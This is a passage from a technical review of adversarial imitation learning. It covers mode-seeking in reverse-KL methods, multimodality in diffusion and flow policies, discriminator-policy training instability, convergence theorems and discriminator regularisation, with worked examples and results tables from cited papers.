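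Without any other noise, the divergences are easy to calculate. B scores the same as A.

| Policy | How often it picks c | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| M with ε = 0.2 | 60% | 0.916 | Infinite | 0.274 |
| M with ε = 0.3 | 40% | 0.511 | Infinite | 0.164 |

The forward KL of M is log(0.5/ε), which is finite for any ε above zero, so the forward KL ranks M above A even at ε = 0.001, when M picks the forbidden action c 99.8% of the time. The reverse KL always ranks A above M, even if M picks c only once in a million times.

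Whether the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, favours A or M depends on how often M picks the forbidden action c. (The values here are for the standard version, which is half the doubled one in the earlier table.) A and M tie at ε = 0.25, when M picks c half the time. Below that rate M scores better, so a perfectly trained GAIL learner with these three options would choose M even if M picked c 40% of the time. Total variation switches at the same point. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, it never rules out an action completely.

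The result depends on the restricted choice of policies. A learner that could set the three probabilities separately would pick a and b half the time each, whichever divergence it minimised. The bandit example shows which compromise each divergence leads to when the learner has to make one, and a real learner may not have to compromise as much.

### What the experiments found

Ke and colleagues' own bandit used ε = 0.28 by default, so M picked c 44% of the time. In their three-by-three grid, the expert goes round an undesirable centre square by two routes, with some randomness in the moves. In both problems, the available policy with the lowest exact reverse KL followed a single mode, while those with the lowest forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence mixed the modes and risked the bad action or square.

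They then trained policies on the same two problems with the variational bound and policy gradients, as one would in a larger task. Again, only the reverse-KL version of the three settled on one mode. This suggests that its preference for a single mode persists despite estimation error, at least on problems this small.

The tests on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, could not extend this result. Ke and colleagues were interested in demonstrations with several modes, but the trained policy that generated their demonstrations had only one. They also mixed in 20% of the true task reward because training kept stalling at saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the policy is still poor. The reverse-KL version's lead over GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah is therefore weak evidence about mode-seeking.

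Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two KL directions without adding the true reward. They trained experts on four MuJoCo tasks and recorded 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step. The learners were behaviour cloning, the reverse-KL method AIRL and the forward-KL method FAIRL. These are the average returns with four demonstrations, over three training runs, when each policy takes its most likely action:

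| Task | Behaviour cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin here and with 16 and 32 demonstrations. FAIRL and behaviour cloning both use the forward KL, so FAIRL's lead supports the paper's conclusion that matching the states matters most. DAgger, which also corrects the mismatch in states, achieved similar scores with 32 demonstrations.

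The comparison between AIRL and FAIRL is less informative. When the policies sampled their actions instead of taking the most likely one, FAIRL, which minimises the forward KL, had the higher average in all twelve combinations of task and dataset size, but Ghasemipour and colleagues add that with enough tuning either method can beat the other on these tasks. Each expert was also a single trained policy, so there were no competing modes to cover or choose between. Ghasemipour and colleagues had proposed that mode-seeking helps imitation when data are scarce, and concluded that their results neither supported nor refuted this.

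The two papers are therefore compatible. On ordinary single-mode tasks, matching the states matters much more than the direction of the KL. When the expert has several modes and the learner can represent only one, the direction can determine whether the learner hits the tree, although the experimental evidence for this comes from toy problems.

### Is the reverse KL safer?

Ke and colleagues argue that a learner that always turns left fails in a predictable and safe way, because the expert has demonstrated similar drives. Committing to one option also helps when time is short. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey of planning methods for control, points out that mode-seeking can prevent dangerous hesitation in changing environments. For example, a car still undecided between left and right a few metres from the tree may have no good option remaining.

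The argument works if every mode is safe and any one of them is enough, but it is weaker when one of the modes is a precaution. Suppose an expert approaching a blind junction stops completely on 2% of approaches and rolls through slowly on the rest, and the recorded state does not distinguish the two cases. A learner that always rolls through slowly has a reverse KL of −log 0.98, or only about 0.02. It does nothing the expert has not done, but it fails to stop on the few approaches where stopping would have prevented a collision.

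The forward KL would be infinite for that learner, so minimising it rules out dropping a behaviour entirely. However, it puts little pressure on the learner to keep a rare behaviour at a useful rate. A learner that stops on 0.1% of approaches, a twentieth as often as the expert, has a forward KL of just 0.04.

Unlike the omission of an optional precaution, the omission of a required reaction is penalised by the reverse KL. If the expert always brakes for a visible pedestrian, a learner that reaches the same state and keeps going does something the expert never does, so the exact reverse KL is infinite. In practice, the state must include the pedestrian, and the demonstrations must contain enough such moments for the discriminator to learn from. Demonstrations often contain too few examples of rare events.

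Mode-seeking also favours common behaviour over good behaviour. If 70% of the demonstrations cut a corner and 30% take it properly, a policy that always cuts it has a reverse KL of 0.36, compared with 1.20 for a policy that never does. So the reverse KL is safer in the specific sense that it discourages actions the expert did not demonstrate. For known hazards, Ke and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty, such as one for hitting obstacles. This penalty would not depend on how often the expert faced the hazard.

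### Do richer policies remove the problem?

The learner in the tree example fails because one bell curve cannot represent two routes. Much recent work on robots uses policies without that restriction. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. A *flow policy* moves random noise to an action along a learned velocity field. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so one policy could pass the tree on either side. Both make the action distribution more flexible, but they usually learn by a form of behaviour cloning, so they do not add state matching.

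Papers disagree on how well this works. *Streaming Flow Policy* (2025) states that flow matching guarantees the ability to model several modes. *VFP* (2025) describes flow policies that average between modes and fail, and adds a hidden variable that selects which mode the policy follows. Both can be right, because a policy that can represent several modes may still fail to learn them from the available data.

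*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested whether flow policies succeed because they capture several modes. It compared them with ordinary regression, which predicts one action, on 28 common benchmarks, with the same network designs for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the block was put where going left or right was equally good, and every action sampled from the flow policy went to the same side.

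They also replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If a policy had learned two routes round a tree, averaging them would steer it into the tree. But the success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. The policies had learned a single cluster of actions in each state. On toy data with two actions for the same state, flow learned both, while regression predicted an action between them.

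This is probably because a camera image or a list of joint angles almost never repeats exactly, so the data contain one action per observation. If the expert went left in one recording and right in a slightly different one, the learner can treat the small difference between the images as the cause. It then turns left for the first image and right for the second, with no randomness.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in an artificial task with four valid modes. The dataset always held 1,000 state-action pairs, divided into 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten, or 10 with a hundred. With one action per observation, the diffusion policy memorised that action, and drawing more samples did not recover the other modes. With a hundred actions per observation, it spread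 its actions evenly over all four modes. Increasing the dataset to 100,000 pairs also solved the problem, and the policy then did as well with one action per observation as with many.

The proposed remedy for robots is to return to the same state and ask the expert for several actions from there. In one example from a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from the resulting policy included three of the expert's four grasps, while all ten samples from a conventionally trained policy approached the same grasp. The method requires a simulator that can be reset, or an expert such as a motion planner that can propose actions without carrying them out, so it can't be used when the expert is a person driving a real car.

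A policy can collapse to one mode even when its training data are balanced. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on Push-T with a mirrored copy of every example in each training batch, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally common. Each of the ten trained policies still pushed mostly in one direction, on average in 97.6% of trials, and that direction differed between training runs. A denoiser calculated directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, produced both directions about equally, so the collapse came from training and not from the diffusion method itself. The choice of divergence therefore doesn't fully predict what a trained network will copy. Diffusion training is closely related to minimising the forward KL, which is mode-covering at its exact minimum, yet these networks each ended up with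 one mode.

Zhang and colleagues blame the usual practice of pairing each action with random noise, because the network then receives similar noisy inputs for opposite actions and learns to blur them together. When they instead matched each action in a batch with nearby noise, the most common direction's share fell to 65%. Random pairing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Chia and colleagues used the standard training method and still recovered all four modes once these were clear in the data.

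### Gaps between the modes

Even a policy that covers every mode can hit the tree. A diffusion or flow policy with deterministic sampling maps its starting noise to an action through a continuous function. If some noise values produce a left turn and others a right turn, some values in between must produce an action in the middle.

Suppose the learner draws a number z from a standard normal distribution and steers to position Lz, stopping at 2 metres on either side. It hits the tree whenever z is between −1/L and 1/L. This happens in 38% of drives with a slope of L = 2 and 4% with L = 20, so the learner rarely steers into the middle only if the slope is very steep.

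In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this trade-off, in which a smooth policy must either give up some well-separated modes or put probability on invalid actions between them. They tested flow policies on four navigation tasks where ordinary regression never succeeded because it followed the average of the routes. On the tasks with two and four routes, the flow policies changed steeply between routes and succeeded at least 99% of the time. On the two tasks with 16 routes, they covered all or nearly all of the routes but changed more gradually, and succeeded only 47% and 41% of the time. The larger number of routes may also have contributed to the failures.

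Many techniques for stabilising neural network training limit how steeply the network's output can change. Applied too strongly to the policy, they can make training smoother but cause the policy to lose a route or drive between two routes.

A policy may not need to cover every mode. Datres and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways. Regression averaged the two and never succeeded, while a policy that had collapsed to one way succeeded 85% of the time. This supports Ke and colleagues' claim that one mode can be enough. It also shows that averaging is a real problem when the data have distinct modes. However, Datres and colleagues estimate that five popular simulated benchmarks have barely more than one mode per state, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a policy can handle the tree.

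Keeping several modes is most useful when conditions change after training. If roadworks close the left-hand route, a learner that copied only that route may fail even though its demonstrations included the other one. But an alternative is useful only if the policy can carry it out. In a task of rotating an object to show its QR code, Zhang and colleagues' method restored a strategy that the ordinary policy had lost, but that strategy succeeded in only 40% of attempts. In two tasks on a real humanoid robot, the method restored an even split between the left and right hands, but the success rate fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in the other.

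## Why the policy and the discriminator may not settle

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator's steps raise the estimated divergence and the policy's steps lower it. Gradient descent on a fixed objective usually settles at a local minimum, but here each network's steps change the other's gradient. The pair can therefore circle the solution indefinitely or spiral away from it, even with exact gradients and unlimited data.

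### Two sensible steps that make things worse

In the simplest example, one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses a number y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing only their own number. For the van, x could be its distance to the right of the middle of the lane, and y could be how strongly the discriminator associates the right-hand side with the learner. When y is positive, the learner steers left, and when the van is right of the middle, the discriminator raises y.

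If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, then

new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel, and the squared distance from the solution becomes (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by the square root of 1.01, and 1,000 steps multiply it by about 145. The van swings from side to side, further each time. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 still increase the distance by 65%.

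Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived this growth rate and showed that the order of the steps matters. If y moves after x and uses the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. A van that starts at distance 1 with y = 0 then remains between 0.98 and 1.03 from the solution, never settling and crossing the middle of the lane about every 31 steps. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) covers games of this type with many variables, where simultaneous steps diverge at any step size but alternating steps stay bounded if they are small enough. GAIL alternates, so this mechanism is more likely to make it oscillate indefinitely than diverge.

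*Damping* subtracts a penalty (μ/2)y² from the maximiser's objective, so that y drifts back towards zero when x is zero. Each step now changes y to y + η(x − μy), and over a full swing the squared distance changes by a factor of about 1 − ημ + η² per step. For step sizes this small, the van now settles if μ is larger than η.

| Method, with η = 0.1 | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
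| Simultaneous steps | 145 |
| Simultaneous, damping μ = 0.05 | 12 |
| Simultaneous, damping μ = 0.1 | 1 |
| Simultaneous, damping μ = 0.3 | 0.00004 |
| Alternating steps | 1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.007 |

Damping introduces an error when it pulls towards the wrong point. If the undamped solution were x = 0 and y = 1, the same penalty with μ = 0.3 would move it to x = 0.3. Training would still settle, but the van would be 30 centimetres off centre.

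Extrapolation does not change the objective. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. Gidel and colleagues also studied averaging, which keeps the ordinary steps but reports the mean of all the positions so far. With alternating steps, the distance between the mean and the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, although the current position keeps circling. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of this kind for players who assign probabilities to a set of options, provided the solution gives every option a nonzero probability and the steps are small enough. Averaging is awkward for imitation because the guarantee applies to the whole series of policies, and the last one may still be oscillating.

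The problem persists with neural networks, which are much more complicated than xy. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) analyses games in which each player's parameters first pass through a nonlinear function. With infinitely small steps and suitable starting points, these games behave like a frictionless pendulum. They also contain points where both gradients are zero but neither player has reached the solution.

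### What imitation adds to the game

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, point out that shifting, interdependent samples make GAIL harder to analyse than an ordinary two-player game. Such samples also undermine the guarantees for estimating a divergence. The discriminator also revises the reward every round, so a reinforcement learning method that reliably finds the best policy for a fixed reward may fail.

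Many versions also train a third network, the *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow from a state. In *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, Sen and Bhatnagar (2025) identify the interaction of policy, critic and discriminator as a source of instability that forces small policy updates and therefore more practice. The critic adds a delay because, after each change to the discriminator, it has to relearn a sum of rewards over roughly 100 steps (with γ = 0.99).

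The policy also determines which states the discriminator is trained on. When an update takes the van somewhere new, such as onto the verge, the discriminator has no examples from there, so its output is close to arbitrary. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a common early failure in which an overconfident discriminator gives poor behaviour a score near 1. At D = 0.999, GAIL's reward is 6.9, ten times the reward for a pair that is equally common in both datasets. The policy may take a large step towards the verge before further training corrects the discriminator.

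The opposite failure occurs when the expert's and learner's data are easy to tell apart. Suppose the expert's log stores steering angles in whole degrees while the learner's angles have decimals. The discriminator can then identify the learner perfectly without any information about driving. D and the reward −log(1 − D) both fall to nearly 0 on everything the learner does. A bad position might get a reward of 0.001 and a better one 0.002, a difference too small to distinguish from the noise in the policy gradient.

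A discriminator that learns too slowly also causes problems. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the adversarial method to language models, attributes noisy rewards to taking only one discriminator step per policy step. To fix this, it takes several discriminator steps, reuses stored examples from earlier rounds, and caps the rewards. More steps help when the discriminator lags behind the policy, but they make the problem worse when expert and policy data are easy to separate, so no single ratio of discriminator to policy steps suits every task.

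Some of the instability occurs even when the discriminator trains on fixed data, with no changing policy. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) trained a discriminator to separate expert data from a fixed set of a million supplementary examples of unknown quality. To stabilise training, they estimated the density ratio separately, using a cloned policy and a clustering of the states for each dataset, and penalised the discriminator for deviating from that estimate. With this penalty, the discriminator's evaluation loss fell faster and more smoothly. The difference in stability was especially large when expert demonstrations were scarce, which made the two sets very unequal in size. The method depends on the separate estimate being good, which is hard to ensure with few demonstrations.

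### GAIL's training dynamics

The xy game suggests why GAIL might oscillate, but it leaves out policies and states. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, wrote down equations for GAIL itself. They treat D and π as free values for each state-action pair, as if no neural network tied them together, and let the step size shrink to zero. With D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, the equations are

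dD(s, a)/dt = ρ_expert(s, a) / D(s, a) − ρ_learner(s, a) / (1 − D(s, a))

dπ(a|s)/dt = d_learner(s) × A(s, a)

Here t is training time, and the *advantage* A(s, a) is how much more discounted reward follows from action a than from the policy's average action in state s. The reward at each step is −log(1 − D) − λ log π(a|s). The second term, with weight λ, is GAIL's optional *entropy bonus*, which rewards randomness to keep the learner exploring.

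The first equation is at equilibrium when the discriminator's output is optimal. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the optimal output is one half everywhere, so the discriminator provides no signal to change the policy. The entropy bonus still changes it, unless the expert is already so random that the bonus has no effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that an exact match is not an equilibrium, and a learner starting there would drift away.

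Suppose that in a single state the expert chooses the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and that the learner already does the same, with D = 1/2 and λ = 0.1. In the paper's simplified one-step equations, the rate of change is −(log(1 − D) + λ log π + λ), which is 0.60 for the first action and 0.82 for the second. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot both rise. Subtracting the average rate leaves −0.11 and +0.11, so the bonus moves the policy away from the expert's (0.9, 0.1) and towards (0.5, 0.5).

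The policy does not get that far, because the discriminator starts to penalise the second action once the learner uses it too often. If the discriminator is always optimal, the two forces balance at about (0.86, 0.14), or at about (0.896, 0.104) with λ = 0.01. The theorem therefore establishes that the bonus biases where training ends up, only slightly if the bonus is small, but not that training oscillates. The bonus even damps the policy's movements, much like the penalty that left the van 30 centimetres off centre.

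Setting λ to zero makes the perfect match an equilibrium again. Ho and Ermon used the bonus in only one of their tasks, so the theorem cannot explain unstable runs of GAIL in general. Luo and colleagues keep the bonus because they consider it essential for exploration and avoiding overfitting.

### The C-GAIL controller

Control theorists can create an equilibrium where one is missing by adding a correcting term to the equations. Luo and colleagues add one correction for the discriminator and one for the policy. The discriminator's correction, −k(D − 1/2), pulls its output towards one half with strength k. The policy's correction has two parts, a term that exactly cancels the pull of the bonus when the learner matches the expert and an adjustable term of strength α. They then prove *asymptotic stability*, meaning that a system starting close enough to the perfect match returns to it.

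The proof covers only a one-step setting, in which an action has no effect on later states. Each state-action pair then evolves separately, with two numbers to track. This removes the feature that distinguishes imitation from ordinary classification, since steering no longer changes the next camera image. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps, which exclude the growth that finite simultaneous steps cause in the xy game.

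The paper's stability condition contains a sign error. The determinant should include +4c², where c is the probability of the state, but the paper has −4c². With the correct sign, the perfect match is stable whenever α < cλ, for any k ≥ 0. Stability in this setting therefore depends on the policy's correction and does not require the discriminator's.

The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical method, C-GAIL, leaves out this correction and only subtracts (k/2)(D − 1/2)² from the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

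The remaining penalty damps the differences in reward that guide the policy. If one pair is nine times as common in the expert's driving and another is nine times as common in the learner's, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.90 and 0.10, and GAIL's rewards for the two differ by 2.2. With k = 1 the outputs become 0.86 and 0.14, and the difference falls to 1.8. With k = 10 they are 0.62 and 0.38, and the difference is 0.5. The policy is pushed in the same direction, but less strongly. At a perfect match the best output is one half with or without the penalty, so the damping does not move the target.

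The practical results are good. The table gives average returns and standard deviations on simulated control tasks:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | C-GAIL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 ± 110 | 2087 ± 187 | 2411 ± 21 | 1937 ± 227 |
| HalfCheetah | 3465 ± 162 | 3293 ± 239 | 3435 ± 50 | 3465 ± 151 |
| Hopper | 2631 ± 19 | 2579 ± 85 | 2636 ± 8 | 2830 ± 265 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 | 298 ± 1 |
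| Walker | 2631 ± 112 | 2589 ± 121 | 2633 ± 12 | 2672 ± 95 |

C-GAIL raises the average return by 16% on Ant and by 1% to 4% on the other tasks. It reduces the spread much more, by a factor of five to ten on the four tasks where GAIL's results varied noticeably. Behaviour cloning has an equal or higher average on four of the five tasks, so these results are better evidence about the reliability of adversarial training than about the need for it.

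Adding the same penalty to GAIL-DAC, a variant that reuses old experience, had a larger effect. With four demonstrations, the return on Ant rose from 3268 ± 1301 to 4239 ± 43, and the number of updates needed to reach 95% of the return fell from 0.92 million to 0.34 million. On Walker, the number of updates fell only slightly, from 0.43 million to 0.41 million. The Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's also fell by more than half on all five tasks. Values of k from 0.1 to 10 all reduced the oscillation of ordinary GAIL.

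The penalty was less reliable on video games. In Q*bert, GAIL scored −7, C-GAIL 429 and the expert 599. In Pong, C-GAIL scored 0.3 and the expert 21, and in Seaquest C-GAIL scored slightly lower than GAIL. Damping can steady a learner that is already close to a solution, but it does not give the discriminator the information it needs to judge screen images.

### Theorems that do prove convergence

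Three papers from 2020 prove that versions of GAIL converge. The proofs differ in what the training converges to and in how much they assume.

The result with the weakest conclusion covers a fairly realistic algorithm. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) alternate single gradient steps on the policy and the reward, as GAIL does. They prove that training approaches a *stationary point*, where both gradients vanish. The policy there may still be poor, because gradients also vanish where the policy is stuck. The proof requires the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features, with a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ that acts as the damping did in the xy game.

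The theorem also requires the ratio of the policy's step size to the discriminator's to be below μ/5. At μ = 0.3, the value in the paper's experiments, the policy's steps must be at least 17 times smaller. In these experiments, Chen and colleagues compared the fixed-feature reward with a fully trained neural network on three simulated tasks. The neural network scored slightly higher, but its training took longer and tended to be unstable. Taking ten reward steps per round instead of one made little difference.

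*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem for the case where both the policy and the reward are neural networks. After T rounds, the gap to the expert is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus an error from the penalty on the reward. The gap is the largest amount by which the expert's return exceeds the learner's under any reward the discriminator could represent, so a small gap means the learner does about as well as the expert, or better, under all of those rewards.

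The proof relies on extremely wide two-layer networks, which behave almost like weighted sums of fixed features. The required width grows like T⁶, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds and about 4,000 times the width. The environment's dynamics must have a matching, nearly linear form, and the learner must always keep some chance of visiting the places the expert visits. The guarantee applies to an average over the T policies, meaning that the finished learner picks one at random before each drive and follows it throughout. The last policy alone may be worse, as in the xy game.

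Guan and colleagues allow general dynamics and reach a global optimum, but they assume finitely many states and actions. They mainly require the objective to be *strongly concave* in the reward's parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A quadratic penalty guarantees this for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, but an ordinary neural network generally fails the condition unless the penalty is very strong. The algorithm also trains the reward to a set accuracy before every policy step. Because the reward is then nearly optimal, each policy step is close to an ordinary minimisation, and most of the circling disappears.

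The speed of convergence depends on the reinforcement learning method. Four of the five versions converge like 1/√T, and the fifth, trust region policy optimisation on a regularised problem, converges like 1/T. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples for the regularised version and sixteen times as many for three of the others. All the bounds also contain a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² or 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 10,000 or a million at γ = 0.99.

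These theorems do not contradict C-GAIL's negative result, because they concern the optimum of an objective that includes penalties, while C-GAIL's result concerns the expert's exact policy. None of the three covers what practitioners usually run, which is a moderately sized deep discriminator, a few updates per round and the final policy as the output. Their guarantees come from damping the discriminator and having it keep up with the policy.

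### Restraining the discriminator

Most practical fixes restrict the discriminator so that its output changes gradually. In the earlier example, the expert always drives in the middle of the lane and the learner drives half a metre to the right. An unrestricted discriminator can output nearly 1 in the middle and nearly 0 everywhere else, so moving ten centimetres closer doesn't increase the learner's reward. If the slope of the raw score V, from which D = 1/(1 + exp(−V)), is limited to 4 units per metre, the best discriminator has V = 1 in the middle and V = −1 at the learner's position. GAIL's reward then rises from 0.31 at the learner's position to 0.44 ten centimetres closer and 1.31 in the middle, which gives the learner a signal it can follow to the middle.

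A *gradient penalty* imposes such a limit softly. It penalises the discriminator when its slope at sampled points, often blends of expert and learner pairs, differs from a target such as 1. The discriminator can still be steep elsewhere. *Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. With common activation functions, the whole network then has a slope of at most 1 everywhere. Both methods, like the Wasserstein distance, depend on the units of the input.

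The *variational discriminator bottleneck* limits the discriminator's information instead of its slope. An encoder turns each state-action pair into a random code, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training caps the average KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard bell curve. If the codes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for the expert and −1 for the learner, that KL is 0.5. The curves overlap, so even the best discriminator misclassifies 16% of the codes. Its output therefore stays away from 0 and 1, and the reward keeps a usable slope. A tight cap also forces the encoder to drop details, ideally accidental ones such as the decimals in the steering log.

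*Replay buffers* store pairs from earlier policies, and the discriminator trains on a mixture of old and new. Its data change more slowly from round to round, and it still recognises mistakes that the learner has stopped making. However, the reward lags behind the current policy. Suppose the van used to spend 80% of its time right of centre and now spends 50% there, like the expert. If 90% of the buffer is old, the discriminator outputs about 0.39 for the right-hand side instead of 0.5, and the reward continues to push the van left after it has reached the middle.

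Another approach replaces the classifier with a more expressive model. In DiffAIL, the discriminator is a diffusion model that tries to remove noise from state-action pairs. Training lowers its error on the expert's pairs and raises it on the learner's, and a decreasing function of the error serves as D. Luo and colleagues tested this method with and without their penalty, using one demonstration:

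| Task | Expert | Diffusion discriminator | With the C-GAIL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3402 | 3382 ± 143 | 3388 ± 41 |
| HalfCheetah | 4463 | 5362 ± 97 | 4837 ± 31 |
| Ant | 4228 | 5143 ± 90 | 4207 ± 37 |
| Walker | 6717 | 6292 ± 98 | 6344 ± 34 |

The penalty reduced the spread on all four tasks, so damping still helps when the discriminator is expressive. The penalty also lowered the return on HalfCheetah and Ant. For imitation, this is an improvement, because the learner without the penalty had scored about 20% above the expert, so its behaviour must have differed from the demonstrations.

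A restricted discriminator no longer estimates the density ratio accurately, and one that is too weak misses real differences. Chen and colleagues note that with a small enough class of rewards, two policies can be almost indistinguishable to the discriminator without being close. The same restriction helps the discriminator generalise from few demonstrations, so how much to restrict it depends on the data.

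### Half a million trained agents

Papers that introduce a stabiliser usually test it in one setting, with the other design choices fixed. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices together and trained over 500,000 agents. The ten tasks included making simulated bodies run and using a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door or hammer a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

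The study drew most settings at random. For each option, such as a particular regulariser, it reported the 95th percentile of performance over all agents with that option. This approximates what someone would get by trying about 13 random configurations and keeping the best, so a method that usually collapses but occasionally succeeds could still score well. Performance was the return averaged over all of training, which rewards fast learning and penalises oscillation only indirectly.

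Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, level with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights. Orsini and colleagues had not seen either of these standard techniques used in adversarial imitation before. Both needed unusually strong settings, and dropout worked best when it removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. The comparison did not include the variational bottleneck.

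Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest running tasks, but it mattered on the simulated humanoid and the hand tasks. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis had earlier concluded that methods that reuse old experience need a gradient penalty, but they had tested only one configuration. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same environments with no explicit regulariser.

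The learning rate explains part of this. Without regularisation, the discriminator did best at a rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A very slow discriminator apparently acts like a regularised one. The theorem of Chen and colleagues instead requires the discriminator to take larger steps than the policy. Learning rates for different networks are not directly comparable, and the theorem assumes a damped reward with fixed features. Still, following the theorem's advice with an unregularised deep discriminator would probably give worse results.

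The discriminator worked best with the largest possible replay buffer, and a single hidden layer was enough. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Starting from a behaviour-cloned policy gave only a small gain, because the policy usually got worse at once. The discriminator and the critic were still random, so their first rewards and predictions undid what the policy had learned. This is direct evidence of the three-way interaction that Sen and Bhatnagar describe.

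### Human demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues had recordings of the door and hammer tasks from both a trained program and a person, and the two led to different conclusions. With the human recordings, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better, which suggests that a discriminator easily overfits to a person's quirks. The best regulariser also changed, to PUGAIL, which treats the learner's data as unlabelled because some of it may already be as good as the expert's. This puts less pressure on the discriminator to reject everything the learner does.

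Removing actions from the discriminator's input improved results with human data but worsened them on most tasks with synthetic data. Human demonstrators pause to think, and their next action can depend on more than the present state. They also decided when a task was finished, while the learner's episodes always ran for 200 steps. An exact match may therefore have been impossible, and the learner may have had to make the same movement at a different speed. A discriminator that receives actions can keep using that difference to tell the learner from the demonstrator, however long training continues.

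Two tasks are too few to support general rules about human data, and some of the hammer recordings were probably failed attempts. The result is mainly a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, because the demonstrations in C-GAIL's experiments and in the study by Chen and colleagues came from trained programs. A stabiliser tuned on such data may need retuning or replacing when the expert is a person.

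### Steady losses in recent systems

The older fixes are still used. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, trains its discriminator with both a replay buffer and a gradient penalty. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues observed that earlier work on instability had mostly tried to improve the discriminator's training. They argued that the formula for turning its output into a reward deserves as much attention.

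A steady training curve can also mislead. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on Klask, a tabletop game in which players hit a ball with a peg. The researchers added several stabilisers, including a rule that froze the discriminator depending on its accuracy on the learner's data, and trained for about five million steps. The discriminator's loss stayed around 0.68 and its accuracy between 55% and 60%. A discriminator that always outputs one half has a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50%, so the learner appeared to have almost matched the expert, but it played poorly.

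When the researchers probed the discriminator, its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. It had learned that experts stay near the ball, but that is far from enough to play well. Its input covered only one moment at a time, so it could not assess how a shot developed. A loss near 0.69 can mean that the learner resembles the expert or that the discriminator cannot detect how they differ, and the training curve looks the same either way. The researchers propose giving the discriminator a history of observations. *ADP* already does something similar by comparing short windows of motion. This exposes more of the behaviour, but it also gives the discriminator more details for telling the learner's data from the expert's.

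## How the discriminator's output becomes a reward

The *reward assignment function* converts the discriminator's score for a state-action pair into a reward for reinforcement learning. The choice of function affects whether rewards stay finite, and it can determine whether the learner tries to finish a task or avoid finishing it.

### Why formulas made for images fail

f-GAN's image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to every pixel, not from the size of the score. A policy gets no such slope, because it has to improve by reinforcement learning. In *ADP*, for instance, the discriminator affects the policy only through the reward. The policy gradient is the average, over the learner's pairs, of

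(the gradient of log π(a|s)) × (the discounted rewards that follow),

so the size of the reward multiplies the gradient directly.

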